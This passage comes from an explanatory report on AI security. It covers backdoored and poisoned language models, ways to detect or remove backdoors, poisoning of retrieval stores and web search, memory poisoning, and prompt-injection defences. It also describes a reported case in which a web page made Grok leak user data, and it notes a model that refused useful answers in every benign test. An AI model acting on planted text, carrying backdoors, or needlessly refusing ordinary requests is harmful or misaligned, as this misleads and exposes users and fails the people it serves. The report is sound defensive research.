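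Another construction works even against a bank that has all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but chooses the program's random starting numbers dishonestly. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any efficient program that inspects a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

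$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible for every such $D$. In other words, no practical scanner raises the alarm noticeably more often for backdoored models than for clean ones.

The strong version of the theorem relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. It covers only two simple kinds of model, neither of them a language model. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker is the company that trains the model. Someone who can only post text on the web has no control over the starting numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

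Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoners. Suppose an attacker has a set $S$ of example inputs, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger, and uses them to train a backdoored model. A defender with a similar set can run the same training program and define

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the newly trained model shows the planted behaviour on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. This gives the defender a trigger detector that is as accurate as the backdoor itself. If the trigger rule is too complicated for the defender to learn from examples, the attacked model could not have learned it from examples either.

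However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. An insurer might have them if it has already caught a few dozen fraudulent invoices, but not if it suspects nothing. The proof is therefore more useful after an attack than before one. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, so the 2022 theorem is still relevant to anyone downloading an open-weight model from a stranger.

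### Removal without detection

A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents techniques for doing this. They are inspired by random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random others.

Suppose that for every $x$ from 0 to 99, the correct answer $f(x)$ is the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 100. A model answers correctly except at 42, where the seller has planted a wrong answer. The buyer doesn't know which input is bad. To get the answer for any $x$, the buyer picks a random number $r$ and uses the rule

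$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r),$$

wrapping around at 100. For $x=42$ and $r=35$, the model is asked about 77 and 35 and answers 39 and 45. The difference is −6, which wraps around to 94, the correct answer for 42. Each question has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on the bad input, so the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. The buyer can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

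This works because the correct answers follow a rule that the buyer knows. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that the defence depends on the properties of the true answers, not on the model. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether an invoice is genuine, so the insurer can't combine the verdicts on two random invoices to judge a third.

The 2022 paper considers a different defence, which adds random noise to each input, as randomised smoothing does. This defence works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

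### Retraining on shards

A developer who learns which documents were poisoned could retrain from scratch without them, which is thorough but takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact method that takes less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each one in isolation. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. To answer a question, the system combines the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote.

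If training costs $10 million and the developer splits the data into 20 equal shards, each shard costs $500,000 to train, assuming, as Bourtoule and colleagues do, that training time is proportional to the amount of data. Removing one poisoned document requires retraining only one model, which costs at most $500,000, and less if the developer can restart from a saved copy.

Poison scattered across the web removes most of this saving. If $m$ poisoned documents fall into the 20 shards at random, the average number of shards affected is

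$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^m\right).$$

Ten documents affect about eight shards, so the repair costs up to $4 million. With 250 documents, all 20 shards are almost certainly affected, and the repair costs the full $10 million. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists deletions from several shards at once as one of SISA's limitations. A developer could put all pages from one website in the same shard, but this wouldn't help against comments spread over thousands of sites.

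Sharding might make poisoning harder. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over 20 shards, each model would be trained on only 12 or 13, far below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set, an attacker would need about 250 in each of 11 shards to control a majority vote, which means roughly 5,000 in total when the documents are spread over all 20. Nobody appears to have tested this extrapolation on language models.

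SISA also suits classifiers better than chatbots. A majority vote can settle whether a car is damaged, but *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) found that it didn't fit tasks such as generating data. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that SISA preserves accuracy on simple tasks but needs to be combined with other methods on complex ones. Twenty weak language models would be a poor replacement for one strong one, and running them all would increase the computation needed for every answer.

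### Keeping poison out

Since removal is expensive or uncertain, many researchers and government agencies emphasise prevention. *AI Data Security*, guidance published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, advises organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures for changes. If a developer later discovers that a website was malicious, these provenance records show which documents came from it and which models trained on them. Developers need this information to use SISA. The records can't, however, show whether a document is malicious in the first place.

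Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. A developer could also drop comments altogether, but this would remove a lot of ordinary conversation from the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering material on dangerous subjects out of the training data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. This addresses the main weakness of unlearning, since further training can't easily revive knowledge that a model never had. But poison is harder to filter by subject because it can be about anything. The documents in Hu and colleagues' most effective attack, for example, read like ordinary technical writing.

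A poison filter also has to catch nearly everything. If it removes 99 percent of poisoned documents and 250 are enough, an attacker can compensate by getting 25,000 as far as the filter. But the developer can tolerate false alarms better than the insurer checking invoices, because discarding one clean document in a thousand would hardly affect a model, while wrongly rejecting one honest claim in a thousand would upset customers.

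Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, so the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they run. Sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval work whatever the trigger is. Separating trusted from untrusted text, as CaMeL does, would not be enough on its own. CaMeL relies on the privileged model to produce a trustworthy plan, and a trigger in the user's own request would reach that model directly.

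### What would settle the question

An experiment on a larger scale could show how worried developers should be. Researchers would train models of several sizes, put them through the same fine-tuning as commercial products, and find the number of poisoned documents $N$ needed to plant a harmful action. They could then fit

$$N \propto D^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the size of the training set. If $\alpha$ is near 0, as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish, collecting more data offers no protection. If it is near 1, attackers need a fixed share of the data, and poisoning the largest models would take an enormous number of documents.

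Researchers could test detection and removal by extending the relearning test for repairs inside a model, which compares a repaired copy with a clean twin. They would train several hundred models, poison some with a variety of triggers, including ordinary ones, and not tell the repair team which models were poisoned. If a scanner raised no false alarms on about 300 clean models, its false-alarm rate would probably be below 1 percent. Small models would keep the cost manageable, but researchers would then have to check that the results hold at commercial size, where each clean twin means paying for another full training run.

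## Can the material a model retrieves be made safe?

Retrieved material is easy to correct once somebody notices an error. If the insurer finds a false price in its claims assistant's document store, it can delete the document in a minute, while a developer who finds one in training data may have to retrain the model. Operators can make a store reasonably safe if they control who adds to it. Nobody has made the open web safe for models to retrieve from. A false page there can mislead a model without any hidden instruction, and an attacker can publish more pages that appear to confirm it.

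### How a planted passage reaches the prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the operator's software splits the documents into short passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, usually a small neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about.

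When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The software computes how similar this vector is to each passage's vector and puts the few most similar passages, often five, into the prompt. The model then generates an answer from that prompt.

Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant what a new windscreen normally costs. The true answer is about $400, but a garage has sent in a letter claiming that $2,000 is normal, and the software has added it to the store with the other correspondence. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If the question is $q=(0.8,\,0.6)$, its similarity to a passage $t$ is

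$$s(q,t)=q_1t_1+q_2t_2.$$

| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The garage's letter | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.996 |
| The insurer's price guide | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| An old windscreen invoice | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Policy terms on glass | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |

If the software retrieves two passages, the model receives the letter and the price guide, but not the old invoice, which would have supported the guide. A second letter scoring above 0.96 would displace the guide as well, and the model would receive only the false price.

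The letter ranks first because it deals with exactly this question, while the guide also covers other repairs. The score measures what a passage is about, not whether it is true or who wrote it.

### False statements need no instructions

The letter could instead contain an instruction to approve the garage's next claim. That would be prompt injection, which Britain's NCSC expects to remain a risk because a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. But a letter that only states a false price contains no command for a filter to find. If the model repeats that price, it is answering from the documents, as it was designed to.

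Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared the two kinds of attack. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each test they replaced one or three of the top ten search results with material promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. They did not publish any of the planted pages on the web.

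| Planted material | Average success across the models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false statements | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% |
| An official-looking source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions worked on Gemini 3 Flash 2.3 percent of the time, while false statements hidden in the same places worked 18.2 percent. Developers have trained models to resist commands in web pages, but a model that rejected every factual claim on those pages would be useless for search.

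The low figure for instructions doesn't show that prompt injection is solved, because the planted instructions were fixed texts. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against models that resisted fixed attacks. The higher figures apply only when the attacker's pages have reached the search results, which takes some effort.

### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues measured how little false text an attacker needs. They took 100 questions from each of three collections, chose a false answer to each, and planted five passages per question in stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not examine the retrieval software or the model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions, respectively. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate was between 94 and 100 percent.

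A larger document store offered no protection because planted passages only have to rank above the best genuine ones for a single question. Souly and colleagues found something similar for training data.

The damage was also hard to notice. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the planted passages changed none of the answers. An insurer that tested its assistant only on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

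Zou and colleagues tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search reduced the success rates only to 87, 93 and 79 percent.
- A filter for unnatural text couldn't separate the planted passages from honest ones, because a language model had written them fluently.
- Removing duplicates had no effect, since each passage had its own wording.
- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped most, but the attack still worked for 41 percent of the questions in one collection.

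The standard test favoured the attacker, because the software retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so in most cases the model received almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those containing the right answer. The test with 50 passages doesn't necessarily contradict this, since many of the other 45 may not have contained the answer. If the argument is right, obscure subjects are the most exposed. For example, there may be no genuine invoices to contradict a false price for a rare windscreen, while there would be many for a common one.

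PaLM 2 is long out of date, but better models may not solve this problem. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that spreads false evidence over several passages, and reports success rates between 82 and 90 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. Larger models were more vulnerable to it than smaller ones because they are better at putting the pieces together.

### An invented fitness tracker

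In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation in China tested live chatbots with a fictitious fitness tracker called Apollo-9. The investigators published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials, and several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the case to introduce a controlled version of the same test.

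The researchers built a private copy of part of the web, with 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones, and had ten AI agents answer 120 shopping questions. The agents could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent recommended an invented brand after seeing a planted page about it. In half the runs, the prompt included a warning about manipulated evidence.

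| Model | Warning | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with fake ratings and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

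Each figure comes from fewer than 120 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Still, the warning clearly helped Kimi K3 and barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made all ten models' answers less useful and increased the amount of text they processed by about a quarter on average.

Across all the models, agents obtained independent evidence about the brand in about 17 percent of runs with the warning, up from about 2 percent without it. That share was the same however elaborate the fake evidence was, but agents endorsed the brand more often when the fake evidence was elaborate. Agents therefore need to check claims more often and give more weight to what they find.

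In Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product. The two tests used different models and questions, and Bi and colleagues also counted weak endorsements such as "worth considering", so a model that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

Searching more widely offers some protection. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of agents that write long reports from many searches, describes evidence that one planted page often has little effect because the agent follows up and compares sources. The attack works much better if the attacker can place a page in the results of every search and make the pages support each other. The review also cites a reason to expect more such manipulation: every site owner gains by influencing what AI systems recommend, and those who don't try lose customers to those who do.

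### Deleting a document and its traces

Once the insurer knows about the garage's letter, it can remove the letter from the store, and the next search won't find it. But someone first has to notice a wrong answer and trace it to the letter. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to trace an answer to the exact stretch of planted text that caused it.

Deleting the letter also leaves behind anything the system has already derived from it. Many agents save notes in a long-term memory and retrieve them in later sessions. If the assistant has noted that windscreens cost about $2,000, the note will remain after the letter is deleted, and it may not mention the garage. A saved summary or a cached answer can also preserve the false price. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a memory can keep the result of an input and reuse it after the input is gone.

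Attackers can also target an agent's memory directly. In an attack called MINJA, someone who could only send the agent ordinary queries got malicious records into its memory more than 95 percent of the time, and the attack achieved its goal 70 percent of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these results came from idealised conditions. In its own tests, on agents that handle health records, filtering memory by trustworthiness was hard because a strict threshold can block every entry and a loose one misses subtle attacks.

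Defences against prompt injection cover such attacks only partly, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). One reason, according to *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), is that an outsider's text appears to come from a trusted source once an agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. Attacks of this kind succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against existing defences. The paper proposes recording the origin of each item when the agent saves it, so that a summary of the garage's letter would still be treated as coming from the garage. In the developers' own tests on eight leading models, no attack succeeded against this design and the agents remained as useful as before.

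Records of origin would also make cleaning up much easier. Suppose the assistant writes a monthly summary of 200 letters and one turns out to be false. If the system has recorded which letters went into which summary, the insurer can delete the affected summary and have the model write a new one from the other 199. This takes one more run of the model and no retraining. Neither repair recovers money the insurer has already paid out.

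If the page is on the web, the insurer can't delete it. The insurer can block the garage's site, but the garage can publish the same claim on another site.

### Marking text and ranking its sources

Spotlighting is one of two common defences that try to make a model treat retrieved text as information only. The operator changes the text to show the model where it begins and ends, for example by putting a special character between all its words. The operator then uses the system prompt to tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Spotlighting requires few resources, and the operator can add it without retraining the model.

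The other defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents and tools has no authority. Developers create training examples in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice that contains an instruction to approve it, and developers reward the model for writing only the summary.

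Both defenses reduce the number of simple attacks that succeed, but neither has withstood determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and past the specially trained Meta SecAlign, though spotlighting stopped more of them on GPT-5 Mini.

Neither defence addresses false statements. Even if a letter about windscreen prices is perfectly marked and the model correctly ignores any instructions in it, the model may still use any false prices in the letter as evidence.

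### Eleven weeks with an open leak

When these defences fail, a model can send its user's data to an outsider. The security firm Adversa AI found that a web page could make xAI's chatbot, Grok, do this if the user asked it to analyse the page. The data included the user's name, approximate location and prompts from the current conversation, according to *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*, an article by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина that relays a report by The Register.

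Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and wrote again on 4 and 10 August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reports that xAI did not respond, while РБК-Украина reports that xAI confirmed receipt but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the first report. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared.

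Eleven weeks is not unusually long. Django's team allows itself 90 days, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. But Microsoft fixed that leak before publishing the flaw, while Grok's users were still exposed when theirs became public. xAI also had earlier warnings. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison drew attention to similar leaks that a researcher had reported in 2024. xAI closed all of those reports as "Informational".

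Ars Technica concludes that developers can't fix the cause of prompt injection and can only add guardrails. Adversa's test of Google's Gemini suggests that developers can also limit what a model's tools can access. The same method got Gemini to produce forbidden content but couldn't steal data, because the tool in which Gemini runs code has no direct access to outside websites. xAI could have closed this route in Grok with an ordinary software change, without teaching the model to recognise the attack. By August, the method had also become less effective at getting Gemini to produce forbidden content, though the researchers don't know whether Google had changed its filters or the model.

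### Choosing sources and counting them

The most reliable defence against false statements is to limit who can write to the store. If the assistant takes prices only from the insurer's own guide, the garage's letter can't affect them. An allow-list of sources is ordinary code. It would have blocked every planted page in Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, because they assumed that attackers don't control government sites, universities or Wikipedia.

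That assumption is partly too optimistic. An approved site may let strangers post content, and the timed Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues described would get past any allow-list that includes Wikipedia. An allow-list also excludes most of what makes web search useful. The claims assistant can't avoid reading invoices from garages, though the insurer can let it use each invoice only as evidence of what that garage charged. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, can then stop an untrusted price from triggering a payment, but it can't ensure that the price is correct.

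Operators can also require several documents to agree. RobustRAG, a method that *GuardRAG* (2026) uses for comparison, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If four passages put the windscreen at $400 and one puts it at $2,000, the combined answer is $400, but the garage can change that to $2,000 by getting three of the five passages into the prompt.

Some defences try to stop planted passages from being retrieved. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two that reduced an attack's success rate from 90 percent to between 0 and 2 percent in one test. The attack altered words in a passage to raise its similarity score. The garage's letter ranks first without such changes, so the result may not apply to it.

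Attackers can also fake agreement. With Gemini 3 Flash, Chen, Ren and colleagues found that the attack worked 39 percent of the time with one planted source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the results made no difference. A defence that counts sources must therefore check that they are independent. The insurer can do this in its own store by giving each registered garage one vote, but on the web one person can own any number of sites. Voting can also suppress correct information, such as a new price guide that contradicts ten old invoices.

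A model can instead be suspicious of unfamiliar claims, but it may then reject true ones too. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on in all ten attacks. But it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without an attack, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using an add-on for it. GPT-5.4-mini gave good answers in all ten cases without an attack, but recommended the invented add-on in all ten attacks.

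### Testing a store against a clean copy

Researchers could measure both protection and repair with two copies of a document store, one of which outsiders are allowed to poison. Both copies can use the same model, so this would cost far less than the same experiment with training data. The attackers would know the defences and would plant instructions and false statements in separate tests. For each question, the researchers would vary the number of planted sources $m$ against the number of honest ones $h$ and record how often the model gives the false answer. As *GuardRAG* does, they would also count the honest passages that the defence discards.

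The researchers would then tell the operator about one planted document and allow a fixed time for cleanup. Afterwards they would put the same questions to both systems, including their memories and caches, and measure the share of answers that differ, $d$. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, they would also run the clean system twice and measure the share of answers that differ by chance, $d_0$. If $d-d_0$ is close to zero on questions related to the planted material, the cleanup worked.

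If false answers become common only when $m$ exceeds $h$, the insurer can protect its store by limiting how much each outsider contributes. That wouldn't be enough for web search, because an attacker can keep adding sites. A defence for the web would have to work even when planted sources far outnumber honest ones, so it would need a way to judge which sources to trust.
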